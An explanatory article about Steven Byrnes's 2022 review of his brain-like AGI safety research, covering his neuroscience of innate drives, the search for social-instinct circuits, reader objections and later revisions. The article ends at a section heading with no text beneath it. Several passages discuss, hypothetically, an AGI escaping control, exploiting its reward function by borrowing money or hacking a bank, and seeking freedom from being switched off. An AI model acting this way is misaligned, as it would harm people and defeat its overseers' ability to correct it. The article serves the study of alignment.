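# Steven Byrnes's 2022 review of research on brain-like AGI safety, and the plans for 2023

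## How did Byrnes spend 2022, and what ideas does the review rest on?

Steven Byrnes is a physicist in the Boston area who works on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), mostly by thinking about neuroscience and algorithms. He began blogging about the subject as a hobby in 2019, according to *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025. He has worked on it full time since March 2021.

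On 14 December 2022, Byrnes posted "My AGI safety research—2022 review, '23 plans" on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk has long been discussed, and on its sister site, the Alignment Forum. The post is an informal progress report, listed as a seven-minute read on GreaterWrong (2022), an alternative front end for LessWrong. He wrote it partly so that readers could tell him if he should be doing something else. The first section covers the first half of the year, and the next three cover his main research project, other research, and outreach in the second half. In a few closing lines, he says 2023 will go on in much the same way.

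Byrnes uses "AGI" to mean AI that can do everything people and societies of people can do, including running long projects unaided. *What's the problem & Why work on it now?* (2022) gives the example of the moon landing, which humans worked out how to achieve without an evolved capacity for space travel like the one birds have for building nests. His safety concern is how a team could build such a system without causing an accident. In the worst case, the AGI would escape control and kill everyone.

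### The year

According to his website, Byrnes earned a doctorate in physics at Berkeley, held a postdoctoral post at Harvard and spent six years at Draper, a nonprofit research laboratory. He left to work on AGI safety with a one-year grant from Beth Barnes, who was giving away money from a donor lottery. In a donor lottery, people pool their donations, and one of them, drawn at random, chooses where all the money goes. When Byrnes announced the grant, he said he planned to learn what algorithm the human brain runs and apply the answer to AGI safety.

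Late in 2021, Byrnes was writing a technical post and realized that its subject was a detail that depended on many beliefs and terms no reader would share. He started a background section, which grew into *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), a series of 15 posts about as long as a 300-page book. The series reorganized nearly everything he had written since 2019. He published the posts roughly weekly from January to 17 May, and they took up almost all of his working time. He has revised them since, most recently for *New version of Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety* (2026).

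Byrnes did little research in late spring and summer. He had a backlog of small tasks, his whole family caught COVID (mildly, but they lost childcare), and he had two conferences and a vacation. He also changed jobs when Jed McCaleb offered him a place at the Astera Institute, a foundation in California. The new job replaced the grant.

Byrnes estimates that his substantive work for the rest of the year was "something like" 45% the main project, 45% other research and 10% outreach. The main project was a search for the brain circuits behind human social instincts. The other research consisted of correspondence, forum comments, stray ideas and parts of a planned long post about what happens once somebody can deploy an AGI. Even if the split held from July to mid-December, the main project got about two and a half months of work, much less than the series took. The review therefore relies on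 the series. It bases its case for the main project on a few opinions listed in bullet points, and the arguments for those opinions are in the series' 15 posts.

### The argument of the series

Brain-like AGI is Byrnes's name for a hypothetical AGI that learns and thinks by principles similar to those of the human brain. His argument is the same whether engineers copy those principles from neuroscience or discover them independently. His definition doesn't require simulated neurons or consciousness, and he expects developers to leave out whatever brain features they can, since some people live independently and hold jobs without a cerebellum. He puts the chance that AGI will be brain-like enough for the series to be very relevant at well over 50%. That estimate depends partly on how capable large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind today's chatbots and agents, can become.

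Byrnes begins the neuroscience by asking which parts of the brain are useful before they have learned anything. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (2022), he says that a part of the brain "learns from scratch" if its first outputs help the animal no more often than chance, and become useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. Most artificial neural networks learn from scratch, because they start with random weights. So does any memory system, because it is useless until it has stored something to recall. Byrnes says the cortex (the brain's outer sheet), the striatum beneath it and the cerebellum at the back all learn from scratch, and he calls them the Learning Subsystem. Together they make up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. In 2022 he gave the figure as 96%, because he included a few structures that he later took out.

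Learning from scratch is a narrower claim than the old idea of the mind as a blank slate. On Byrnes's view, the genome still supplies the learning rules, the large-scale wiring, and settings such as how fast each region learns. Learning from scratch also doesn't have to mean learning from the outside world. He imagines a bird that is born able to recognize a good song but not to sing one. It learns to sing by trial and error, and the result is a behavior that people would call instinctive.

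The rest of the brain, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. It is small (the hypothalamus is about 0.3% of an adult brain, according to Byrnes's September 2022 *Book review* of a work on its hormones), but it holds the instincts specific to each species. In *Two subsystems* (2022), Byrnes compares its contents to what programmers call business logic, such as the mundane code that attaches a particular form to a tax filing if the company is in California. The Steering Subsystem's equivalents include a rule for getting goosebumps when cold and a rule for which muscles to contract and which hormones to release when vomiting.

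Some of these circuits work without learning. Mice have one in the brainstem that detects an expanding dark shape overhead, usually a bird, and makes them run. Byrnes argues that evolution could not have made this reflex depend on the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its own set of visual patterns and the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will come to represent "bird". That would explain why the brain processes vision twice, once in the cortex and once in the superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem.

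The Steering Subsystem also trains the Learning Subsystem. Byrnes suggests that a squirrel's cortex and a human's run roughly similar learning algorithms, and that they turn out so differently in large part because the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts while the human's rewards gaining status.

That makes the brain, in his terms, a model-based reinforcement learning system, in which an agent builds a model of the world, uses it to plan, and learns from a reward signal. He uses the term loosely. A child who touches a hot stove becomes less likely to do it again, which is reinforcement. The child can also foresee that a plan would end with a hand on the stove, which requires a model. The reward function is the code, or in the brain the innate circuitry, that determines what counts as good or bad for the learner. Byrnes calls the brain's reward function "innate drives". He holds that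 all human desires, including the desire for justice, come directly or indirectly from these drives.

For example, when the body runs short of food, innate circuits in the Steering Subsystem produce hunger, reduce fertility and growth, dull pain, and start rewarding the cortex for getting something to eat. Those circuits don't represent cafés, money or lunchtime, which the cortex learns about over years. Meanwhile, a large set of circuits that Byrnes calls Thought Assessors learns to predict the Steering Subsystem's signals from what the person is thinking, so the thought of the café on the corner comes to predict the taste of food.

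Suppose a hungry person thinks of going to the gym. The predictors forecast no food, the Steering Subsystem combines that forecast with the state of the body and returns a low value, and the thought fades. The person then thinks of walking to the café. This time the forecast includes food, so the Steering Subsystem returns a high value and the thought lasts long enough for the person to start walking. After lunch, the same thought would get a lower value. The plan to visit the café is learned, the drive behind it is innate, and the person needs both to get fed.

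A rat experiment that Byrnes often cites supports the separation between learned forecasts and innate valuation. The rats had learned to avoid a lever that appeared before a squirt of very salty water. When the experimenters deprived them of salt for the first time, the rats went straight for the lever, although nothing pleasant had ever followed it. Trial and error alone cannot produce that switch. On Byrnes's account, the rats' general estimate of the lever was still negative, but a separate predictor predicted salt, and the Steering Subsystem, which monitors the body's need for salt, overrode the estimate.

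If AGI works in the same way, its source code will have what *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* calls a "reward function slot", and the programmers can put anything in it. Byrnes worries that they will fill it with whatever gets results. They will include some curiosity, because an AGI probably needs it early in training, but an AGI probably does not need compassion. His main evidence is high-functioning sociopaths, who can do science, carry out elaborate plans and answer quiz questions about ethics correctly without caring about ethics. He grants that they have some social instincts, so the example shows that intelligence doesn't require the usual set, but it is weaker support for his broader view that no social instinct is essential.

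The tempting reward functions are dangerous. A reward for raising a company's bank balance would work well for a while, then fail once the system was competent enough to borrow the money or hack the bank. Nobody knows how to write code for the safer-sounding reward of being helpful, because the AGI would form its concept of helpfulness during training, somewhere among billions of unlabeled parameters.

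The work of Jeff Hawkins, a neuroscience writer and entrepreneur, helped push Byrnes toward the two-part picture, but Hawkins draws the opposite conclusion from it. He argues in *A Thousand Brains* that a cortex by itself has no goals, so a machine that copies the cortex is no more dangerous than a map. Byrnes agrees that a cortex alone has no goals, but replies that nobody intends to build one by itself. He says a useful AGI will have something steering it, and that Hawkins hardly considers what that will be.

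### Who disputes learning from scratch

Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker hold that evolution equipped the mind with specialized modules, and Byrnes expects them to reject the idea that the cortex starts out useless. He expects the same of the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, and of anyone who likens the newborn cortex to a neural network that evolution has already trained. He counts Hawkins and the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly among those who agree with him. He thinks most neuroscientists have never asked which parts of the brain learn from scratch. A veteran of the field told him that the question sounded too much like "nature versus nurture", a debate that everyone had tired of in the 1990s.

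Byrnes answers the evolutionary psychologists partly by saying that innate behavior is real and important but comes from the brainstem and hypothalamus, so newborns' abilities are evidence against his view only if the cortex produces them. He cites a 2023 paper in which Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph argue that the cortex does not control eye, face, head or limb movements at birth and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond.

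He also points out that the cortex looks much the same from place to place, even though it handles vision, language and planning. A single learning algorithm fed with different data would account for this, much as one neural network design can learn to produce text or music. A more technical argument concerns the cerebellum, where some 50 billion tiny granule cells mix incoming signals in ways that look random at small scale. A genome of less than a gigabyte could hardly specify each connection, and if the mixing is random, the cells downstream can use it only by learning. Byrnes gives most weight to his own experience of assuming the hypothesis for years while trying to explain facts about the brain, and repeatedly finding explanations that satisfy him. That is a fair reason for him to keep assuming it, but weak evidence for anyone else, since he also judges which explanations are good.

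The best objections came from a commenter with a detailed knowledge of neuroscience, who asked why evolution would not give the cortex a head start if it could. When experimenters keep animals' eyelids shut from birth, the visual cortex still has neurons that respond to edges at particular angles. Byrnes's post can account for such cases because it allows for learning in the womb, where spontaneous waves of activity in the retina might provide data to learn from. But allowing for this makes the hypothesis much harder to test by studying newborns.

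Byrnes has the stronger argument in the exchange over whether built-in structure rules out learning from scratch. Image-recognition networks have a built-in bias toward patterns among neighboring pixels, yet they still start from random weights and have to be trained. The commenter came to agree that a program could plausibly reach a state much like the brain's through learning, and that whatever evolution put into the cortex was probably not strictly necessary. That concession matters more for AGI safety than the anatomy does, because programmers who build a learning algorithm with a reward function have to choose that function, whether or not a baby's cortex comes with some useful wiring.

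### Outreach

Byrnes keeps outreach to about a tenth of his time because he finds it slow and stressful and does not think he is especially good at it. He makes an exception for neuroscientists, whom he believes he is unusually well placed to reach. He wrote the series partly for them, with early posts for beginners, and later in 2022 he also appeared on a podcast.

He had also just prepared a one-hour talk from the series, and in the review he invites anyone he had turned down for lack of a talk to ask again, as long as he would not have to travel. A transcript of one delivery, *EAI Alignment Speaker Series 1*, went online in March 2023. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an article in Asterisk, describes Byrnes's two subsystems as shedding new light on how the brain trains itself. Its writer had proposed a related theory in 2016, that evolution gave the brain many specialized training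 signals.

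## What was the main research project, and why might it make AGI safer?

Byrnes's main project in 2022 was to find out which circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem produce human social instincts, the innate reactions and drives that give rise to things like compassion, friendship, spite and the sense of fairness, and how those circuits work. In the case of altruism, he wants to find the innate circuitry that explains why people sometimes find an altruistic act rewarding in itself. The cortex learns the concept of altruism, so he isn't looking for a separate circuit for each English word.

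A good answer would look like pseudocode, an informal outline of a computer program, and would have to fit everyday behavior, make evolutionary sense, and match what particular neurons do. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 15. Conclusion*, the last post of the series, Byrnes explains in machine-learning terms that he wants to know the brain's reward function, rather than how its reinforcement learning algorithm works.

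Such circuits may not exist, since children could learn to care about other people because doing so benefits them. Byrnes's usual counterexample, in later versions of the series, is the desire to be liked or admired. He would be more pleased to learn that Tom Hanks secretly thinks highly of him than that an obscure official does, even if the official could do more for his career. Small children crave admiration even when it gets them nothing. The desire also varies a lot between people, and some psychopaths seem to lack it, which looks to him more like variation in sensitivity to pain than like a useful habit everyone picks up. These observations aren't decisive, because a learned desire for approval could easily extend to film stars. Experiments give firmer support by showing that groups of neurons in the hypothalamus can drive innate social behavior, at least in rodents.

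### The symbol grounding problem

Suppose Jun tells you that Xiu thinks you're cute, and you feel a rush of pleasure. Byrnes gives this example in his 2024 essay *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, but in 2022 he was already working on the puzzle it raises. On his account, your cortex stores what you know about Jun, Xiu and cuteness as learned patterns without labels, which he caricatures as a vast number of entries like "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". The puzzle is how a circuit that evolution fixed long before Xiu was born can react to one particular combination of these patterns.

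The genome can't wire the circuit to the neurons that represent Xiu's opinion of you, for the same reason it can't wire a reflex to a mouse's learned concept of a bird. If the brain learns the connection instead, its learning algorithm needs a signal that indicates when it is right, and somebody still has to explain how the brain computes that signal. This is fairly easy for food, because the tongue and gut eventually detect whether you ate, but no sense organ detects whether another person admires you.

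Rough information about the patterns would not be enough. The genome can determine that one region of cortex handles sounds and another handles sights. But if Jun had said instead that Fang thinks you're cute, you might have felt something very different, even though, as Byrnes points out, the two messages consist of the same general kinds of data.

Byrnes admits that the problem might have no solution, which would mean that the cortex does not learn from scratch. He told one commenter that he would then have to throw out much of the neuroscience in the series. But he has other reasons to believe in learning from scratch, so he uses that assumption to narrow his search for a mechanism. He says that if he finds a plausible one that fits the assumption, he will bet that it is right.

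In 2022, Byrnes had some ideas about what a solution could look like. One of his practice cases is imprinting in geese. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling fixes on a conspicuous object, usually its mother but occasionally a boot, and follows it. Byrnes proposes that during those hours, a crude visual detector in the brainstem fires at anything vaguely like a mother. Each time it fires, it trains a dedicated predictor to respond to whatever the gosling is seeing. The training then stops permanently, leaving a predictor that recognizes that particular object. The predictor sends its output along a connection specified by the genome, so innate circuits can reward the gosling for staying close.

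Byrnes offers this as an exercise, and says he hasn't read deeply about geese. A commenter objected that a predictor that stopped learning on the first day would gradually lose accuracy if the bird's learned concepts kept changing. The same could happen in an AGI whose kindness depended on such a predictor. Byrnes wasn't sure the drift would occur, but he doubted it could be fixed directly, because after the critical period there is nothing independent to check the predictor against.

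Xiu is a harder case because no simple detector can measure what Xiu feels. Byrnes's main idea here was "little glimpses of empathy", which he now calls transient empathetic simulations. For example, a predictor might learn to make you cringe when someone is about to punch you in the stomach. In your cortex, the pattern for another man getting punched partly overlaps with the pattern for you getting punched, so seeing him get punched triggers the same predictor, but more weakly. For a fraction of a second, the Steering Subsystem receives a signal about another person's feelings in a form that innate circuits can use.

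Brief, involuntary empathy could underlie cruel instincts as well as kind ones. For example, an innate circuit could respond to a rival's pain with pleasure, which would be schadenfreude. Ordinary empathy is slower and often takes effort, and Byrnes thinks it always pushes toward concern for the other person.

The idea had two problems. First, the Steering Subsystem would need some way to tell an echo of his pain from a prediction of your own. Second, the predictor makes an error every time he gets punched and you don't, so ordinary learning should gradually remove the echo. Byrnes thought both were solvable, but in 2022 he could not yet explain a single human instinct this way. He published a fuller proposal in 2024.

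### Two plans for a safe AGI

The project is part of the larger question of how to give a brain-like AGI good motives, for which Byrnes describes two plans. Under Controlled AGI, developers decide what the system should want, such as to do whatever its user asks or to design a better solar cell without catastrophic side effects, and then shape its desires as directly as they can. Under Social-instinct AGI, they give it a reward function inspired by human social instincts and let its particular goals develop. *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* explains that developers would not know these goals in detail, so their confidence would come from knowing which drives produced them.

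Byrnes wanted researchers to pursue both plans, controlled AGI and social-instinct AGI. Humans show that social instincts sometimes lead to altruism, but nothing in nature shows that a controlled AGI is possible. Researchers can also combine the plans. A team building a controlled AGI for one task might add social instincts as protection against wildly unexpected behavior, and a team building a social-instinct AGI could use direct control while debugging it. Byrnes still listed both plans at the end of 2025.

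The review gives two arguments for the main project, and the one he calls modest doesn't depend on choosing the social-instinct plan. He hopes for a science that can make predictions of this form:

innate drives (X) + life experience (Y) → what the adult is trying to do (Z)

For an AGI, X is the reward function, Y is the training environment, and Z is whatever the trained system ends up wanting. Nobody can yet predict Z from X and Y. Humans could serve as real examples, because researchers can observe a good deal about how people grow up and what they come to want, but they don't know X for humans. Finding it would let researchers test the new science against those examples. Byrnes says building that science would still be very hard.

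This argument is fairly sound, though human examples would teach researchers less than their number suggests. People grow up in very different circumstances, but nearly all have similar innate drives. They therefore reveal little about what happens when those drives change, which is what an AGI developer would most want to know. Psychopaths and other unusual people would help a little.

The bolder argument is that developers might be able to adapt parts of human social instincts for an AGI, probably together with ingredients that have no biological counterpart. Byrnes firmly opposes copying the whole set, because he doesn't want an AGI with bad human instincts such as teenage angst, bloodlust or a zero-sum drive for status. The same instincts also may not produce the same results in an AGI, which will probably have no human body, won't grow up as a human child does, and will be more able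 to modify itself.

So the fact that humans are mostly safe doesn't show that an AGI with human instincts would be, unless the AGI resembled humans in every respect. Without that resemblance, developers would need to understand how drives and experience combine to produce moral intuitions, and Byrnes says the textbook on that has yet to be written. Using the bolder idea safely would therefore require the science that Byrnes hopes for in the more modest argument.

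People new to the subject often suggest raising an AGI in a loving human family. Byrnes replies that people have tried this with wolves and chimpanzees, and some of them lost limbs. A loving upbringing works only if it can act on innate social instincts. In 2017, the computational neuroscientists David Jilk, Seth Herd, Stephen Read and Randall O'Reilly made a more careful proposal, which was to install human-like social instincts first and then provide the family. Byrnes thinks that would probably work, but he worries about how long it would take.

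Byrnes argues that because computer chips switch roughly ten million times faster than neurons, an AGI could learn about 1,000 times faster than a person, even if engineers are 10,000 times worse than the brain at running computations in parallel. At that speed, it could get through 20 years of experience in a week. Two thousand hours of live conversation would add about 12 weeks, unless many copies could talk to different people at once and pool what they learned. A developer who skipped the conversations would have a large head start. Byrnes suggests that an AGI might learn mostly by watching videos, which developers can speed up, but he doesn't know whether that would work.

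### Why he made it a priority

Byrnes justifies the time he spends on the project by arguing that it is impactful, tractable and neglected. His case for impact rests on the two arguments above and a guess about how the work would be used. Developers who use whatever reward function gets results can switch the system off and try again when it misbehaves, but only until it becomes too capable for that to be safe. Byrnes hopes that if they notice this in time, they will search the literature for a better reward function and find something there.

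Byrnes also wants neuroscientists to work out the social instincts long before they work out how the cortex models the world, because understanding the cortex would help people build AGI, while understanding the instincts would help make it safe. But by his estimate, the cortex gets orders of magnitude more research effort, and neuroscientists who think in terms of algorithms are especially likely to study it. Asterisk's article makes a similar complaint about AI researchers, who have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have hardly explored which training signals to use.

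Byrnes argues that the project is tractable because the brain contains a specific solution to a concrete problem, and he is "merely" trying to find out what it is. This shows that an answer exists, but not that he can find it with the available evidence, and the hypothalamus is small, deep and hard to study. He also felt that he was making steady progress, which is relevant but hard for others to check.

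The case that this work is neglected is stronger. Byrnes knew of a dozen or so people applying neuroscience to AGI safety, but none who approached this puzzle as he did. He was quite sure that nobody else in AGI safety cared about the algorithmic role of neuropeptide receptors in the lateral septum, a small region deep in the brain. The closest group was AIntelope, which was interested in the same general problem but used very different methods. He hoped the two approaches would be complementary.

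An outside survey from the same year, *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (Thomas and Eli, 2022), counted about four people working on brain-like AGI safety, namely Byrnes and three independent researchers on related projects he had proposed. Thomas, who had not read the whole series, was glad that some people were doing this work and expected it to yield useful ideas. He put the chance of brain-like AGI at about 30%, far below Byrnes's estimate. At 30%, a handful of researchers still looks like too few, though the case for adding many more is weaker than it would be at Byrnes's estimate.

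### How far he had got

Byrnes describes his method as four steps:

- (A) think of plausible theories, or pseudocode, for how social instincts might work
- (B) read the literature on the relevant parts of the hypothalamus and brainstem, including how they connect to areas such as the striatum
- (C) try to match the theories with the literature, and repeat
- (D) if several theories survive, work out which experiments would decide between them, and somehow get them done

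Almost all of Byrnes's work on the project in the second half of 2022 was reading (step B). The reading gave him a better sense of what to look for and where, and by December he was ready to spend more time on theories and matching. He had not seriously started on experiments and suspected they would be intractable. If human social instincts differ from a rat's in important ways, the decisive experiments would have to be on humans, and he doubted anyone could do them.

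Byrnes says in the review that he still doesn't know how social instincts work. He thought the project would be worthwhile even without the experiments, because several plausible theories would be better than none. That is true for the modest argument, where a rough account is a start. But it would matter a great deal which theory was correct if someone were about to put one into an AGI's reward function.

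### Objections from readers

One commenter asked whether publishing the results might help someone build a socially skilled AI, or increase s-risks, the risks of a future with suffering on an enormous scale. Byrnes is not worried about social skill, because an AGI could learn to manipulate people by forming a good model of them, as sociopaths already do. A person can learn to manipulate a car engine the same way. He thinks the instincts mainly affect what an agent wants. Thomas and Eli likewise judged his research less likely than other work to have harmful uses.

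The worry about suffering is harder to answer. The commenter imagined a developer who takes the published reward function, assumes that nothing else is needed, and creates a hell. An AGI that cared about people in a distorted way might keep them alive and miserable, while one that wanted only paperclips might kill everyone but would have no particular reason to make them suffer. Byrnes replied that developers will probably end up with distorted versions of human values whether he publishes or not, because some obvious approaches lead there, and he would rather they had better tools. He expects publication to reduce s-risks on balance, but says that the considerations are hard to quantify and reasonable people can disagree. He offered to email his rough notes on them, so the published exchange contains only part of the case.

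He also conceded that he might not publish everything. He thought it unlikely that explaining social instincts would require explaining in detail how the brain's learning algorithm works, but if it did, publishing it all could bring AGI sooner.

Another reader asked how many humans would behave well if they had superhuman power. If people cooperate mostly because they fear punishment, copying their instincts won't help much with an AGI that nobody can punish. Byrnes answered by citing Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who said in 2018 that he would give two researchers he named "the keys to the universe" and expect them to hand the keys back. Byrnes had found that some people consider this obvious and others naive, and he had no strong opinion. He added that anyone able to build a virtual human could probably leave out envy and the drive for status.

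That would remove some motives for abusing power, but an AGI without envy could still be honest only because it might be caught and punished. Byrnes returned to this problem in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), after wavering for a long time over whether it was real.

The same reader then pointed out that people care a lot about other people, less about apes, even less about the mammals they farm by the billion, and not at all about microbes. If the instinct is to be kind to whatever resembles oneself, an AGI with that instinct would be kind to other AGIs.

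Byrnes doubts that resemblance is what matters. Dogs can be nice to humans and goats, and he suspects that people like elephants for their cute faces and the way they move. He guesses that the brainstem uses crude innate detectors to decide that something is probably a person, or is cute. The best-studied detector responds to faces and seems to detect little more than three dark blobs in an inverted triangle. (He placed it in the superior colliculus, but was less sure of the location by the time of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*.) An AGI's programmers could instead use an ordinary image classifier that responds to whatever they choose. He thinks it would be easy to make an AGI that found cockroaches adorable and kittens disgusting.

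This is a good answer to the objection as the reader put it, because it separates the instinct from who has it. But a detector this crude produces both false negatives and false positives. An AGI that felt nothing for some humans would be dangerous, and Byrnes says that one full of compassion for microbes or teddy bears would also be a very big problem.

Byrnes also worried that adult social emotions might develop only through many live conversations, which are slow and expensive to provide, and that these emotions might be linked, so that removing envy would damage something worth keeping. For example, the series suggests that a sense of fairness might grow from the same innate reactions as jealousy, so an AGI without jealousy might not care whether the world was fair. In 2022 he already expected the circuits for compassion and schadenfreude to be mostly separate. He is more confident of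 that in the January 2026 revision of *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, but he expects side effects from removing the circuits for cruelty and thinks that other good and bad instincts may be impossible to separate.

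## What did Byrnes revise, and what stayed unsettled?

Byrnes reports few changes of mind in the review. His one clear admission is that some of the neuroscience in the first half of the series was wrong and would change in the next version. He says that none of the mistakes matters much for AGI safety, and that nearly all of them were in passages he had marked as especially speculative. He is mostly proud of having made progress since, and invites readers who object to that attitude to argue with him.

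He doesn't list the mistakes, so anyone who wants to check has to read the changelogs at the end of the posts in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*. These typically begin in July 2024, with a single entry covering all changes since the first version. Readers can see from them what he later corrected, but not which errors he had in mind in December 2022.

### The corrections

Byrnes labels one correction a "BIG CHANGE" in the changelog of *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*. In 2022 he wrote that the whole telencephalon, the large front part of the brain, learns from scratch. The neuroscientist Larry Swanson divides it into the cortex, the striatum and the pallidum, and Byrnes now makes the claim only for the cortex and striatum. He thinks parts of the pallidum belong with the innate circuitry because they are basically an extension of a brainstem system that regulates arousal. Other parts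 could count as learned or innate, depending on where one draws the line between a learning algorithm and its inputs and outputs. He may well have known about this error by December 2022, because he had spent the summer and fall reading about the basal forebrain, which includes some of the pallidum.

He also withdrew the claim for the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with the cortex. He still thinks one of its main jobs is to help run the cortex's learning algorithm, but it does other things, and he didn't want to overclaim. These two changes lowered his estimate of how much of the brain learns from scratch.

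Another change, to Byrnes's comparison of brain-like AGI to "actor-critic" reinforcement learning, is harder to interpret. *“Intro to brain-like-AGI safety” series—just finished!* (2022) added the phrase "with a multi-dimensional value function". The 2026 text of *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 15. Conclusion* has the same comparison without the phrase, and Byrnes gives no reason in the changelog. In an actor-critic system, one component chooses actions and another learns to estimate how well things will go. That estimate, the value function, is usually a single number, but a multi-dimensional one would forecast several things at once, such as food and pain. Byrnes still describes the Thought Assessors, his many learned predictors, as roughly the value function, so he has probably dropped the wording and kept the idea.

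The other changes to the neuroscience in these posts are small. Byrnes gave Lennart Heimer most of the credit for an idea about the striatum that he had attributed to Swanson, and mostly replaced "neocortex" with "isocortex". The changelog of *Two subsystems* contains new links, rewording and a longer discussion of when AGI might arrive, but no corrections of neuroscience errors.

### Did the errors matter?

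Byrnes's claim that the errors don't matter for safety holds for those he has identified. His safety argument needs a large learned model of the world whose contents are unlabeled, and a separate reward function that somebody has to write. Reclassifying the pallidum affects neither. When a reader asked whether curiosity might come from the way the telencephalon is organized, Byrnes replied that it can be a little arbitrary which side of the boundary is credited with a connection between the two. The location wouldn't matter to an AGI's programmers, who would care about what the circuit computes.

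Some of the argument doesn't depend on claims about the brain. In *New version of Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety*, Byrnes uses the example of MuZero, a program that learned to play board games and video games. If its reward were always zero, he says, it would produce random outputs forever and would never start fighting for justice.

An error about the cortex would be much more serious. Byrnes says in the conclusion that if his neuroscience is "a bunch of baloney", readers should throw out the rest of the series too. He knows of no careful, well-researched analysis of his claims and suggests that somebody write one, a project he rates at three stars out of five. He deducts one star because he is confident that he is right (unjustifiably so, he admits), and another because parts of the project come close to working out the brain's learning algorithms, which he rates at minus five stars. He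 therefore has a safety reason for not wanting some of his foundational claims examined too closely, which may be sensible but leaves outsiders with less evidence about them.

The commenter who challenged learning from scratch was addressing this more important point. Byrnes had argued that granule cells mix their inputs at random. The commenter replied that the cortex contains orderly maps, in which neighboring granule cells respond to similar things, so evolution could prepare the next layer even if the exact connections were random. Byrnes still uses his random-mixing argument for both the cortex and the cerebellum, though it looks stronger for the cerebellum. In 2026 he remained "quite confident" in the overall hypothesis.

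His other defense is that he had flagged the mistakes as speculative. That is less convincing if his claim about the telencephalon was one of them. He presented learning from scratch as a hypothesis that lacked consensus, but assumed it for the rest of the series. However, the exact boundary was always a guess, and the corrected claim is narrower and easier to defend.

### What he added in 2026

In much of the January 2026 revision, Byrnes responds to comments he had received since 2022. Several people had told him that interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, would be enough to make brain-like AGI safe. He answers that some of what an AGI learns may be impossible to explain, like the thousands of hunches a charismatic salesperson relies on. Even if researchers could decode one entry in its world-model with careful study, there might be millions more, and the AGI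 would keep changing them as it learned. He still supports interpretability research as one part of a plan.

He also had to defend a point that had seemed obvious in 2022, that Goodhart's law is a problem for AI. Under this law, a measure tends to stop reflecting what people want once somebody optimizes for it. AI researchers were used to programs exploiting loopholes in their instructions, but the chatbots that came later mostly did what people meant. For example, if you ask Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to make sure a file has no memory leaks, it usually won't just delete everything in the file.

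Byrnes replies that LLMs get their abilities overwhelmingly by imitating people. He thinks this makes them more likely to follow instructions sensibly, but also prevents them from figuring things out far beyond what humans already know. That limit seems less plausible at the end of 2026 than it did when he wrote the reply. A brain-like AGI would learn by pursuing rewards, so he expects it to lack the protection that imitation gives. If he is right, LLMs should also lose some of that protection as developers rely more on reinforcement learning.

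The rewrite most relevant to safety is about instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same useful things, such as resources and freedom from being switched off. Byrnes says this isn't inevitable, because it comes from caring about the state of the world well into the future. An AGI with no such preferences would get little done and would lose out to a competitor's AGI that had them. But people have a mixture of preferences, and societies of people have still developed science and a global economy. He thinks a brain-like AGI might work the same way, if someone can work out how. In 2021 he had already rejected the view that a powerful AI must care only about future outcomes, so his position didn't come from the corrections to the brain map.

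### Would an AGI be conscious?

In the second half of 2022, Byrnes started a long post about what to do once somebody can deploy an AGI, one of his larger projects apart from the search for social instincts. He was writing it mainly to make himself think about the subject, and he published it in pieces.

In one of them, *Thoughts on AGI consciousness / sentience* (2022), he begins with what causes people to say they are conscious. If he looks at his watch and says it is 8:00, the watch must be one of the causes of his statement, or he could not get the time right. By the same reasoning, consciousness, whatever it is, must help cause people's descriptions of it. Byrnes thinks he understands reasonably well how the brain produces these descriptions, and he sees nothing in that process that resembles consciousness as people intuitively imagine it. He concludes that consciousness either doesn't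 exist or isn't a fundamental part of reality, a view known as illusionism.

He then argues that if a computer described its experience the way people do, and for similar underlying reasons, it would be as conscious as a person and he ought to care about its well-being. He didn't think this applied to GPT-3, an early LLM, because it produced such descriptions for very different reasons.

Byrnes expects powerful AGIs to be conscious even if their developers try to avoid it, a view he thinks is unusual among AGI safety researchers. An AGI that can invent technology will have to learn better ways to brainstorm and plan, which he thinks involves examining its own thinking. He believes this process produces human-like self-awareness.

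One reader objected that "consciousness" covers many properties that happen to go together in humans, and that future AIs will have only some of them. Another suggested that experience might depend on the physics of the brain, so the same program running on a chip could have no experience. Byrnes asked whether the chip would still describe its experience exactly as a person does. If so, he argued, experience isn't what causes the person's description either.

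That is a reasonable answer to the second reader, but the first objection is a bigger problem for Byrnes. An AGI could monitor its own planning closely without feeling anything like pain, and whether it can suffer matters a great deal for how people should treat it. Byrnes left what to do about conscious AGIs for a later post, though he noted that the AGIs might end up in charge and could then look after themselves.

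### Could good AGIs stop bad ones?

*What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) considers what happens if one careful team builds a safe AGI. Other teams could still build dangerous ones, and Byrnes doubted that the safe AGI could protect everyone without doing things its makers would find unacceptable, because destroying things is often easier than protecting them. An AGI that answers to cautious people may also have to get their approval and obey the law, constraints that an out-of-control AGI can ignore.

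Competition adds to the problem, because supervising an AGI takes time. In his 2026 remarks on interpretability, Byrnes imagines a firm that keeps pausing its AGI to inspect it while a careless competitor runs 100,000 AGIs at full speed. The careful firm might compensate with a long head start or many more computers. Nobody knows how easily a single AGI could do irreversible damage, so it is unclear how much these advantages would help.

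Comments and correspondence about the post changed Byrnes's thinking, and he said in the review that he hoped to explain how in a follow-up. At the end of 2025, after going back and forth many times, he still hadn't decided whether to revise the post. That year he had tried to write about worlds with several competing AGIs, including the balance between offense and defense, but ended up with a lot of notes and "much lingering confusion". By then he expected more strongly that a single superintelligence would become dominant, so he figured the question probably didn't matter and gave up for the time being.

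That is a good reason for him to work on something else, but much of the problem would remain even if he is right. The developers of the leading AGI would still have to decide whether to use it to stop everyone else, and what to let it do.

### Would an AGI raised in virtual reality care about the real world?

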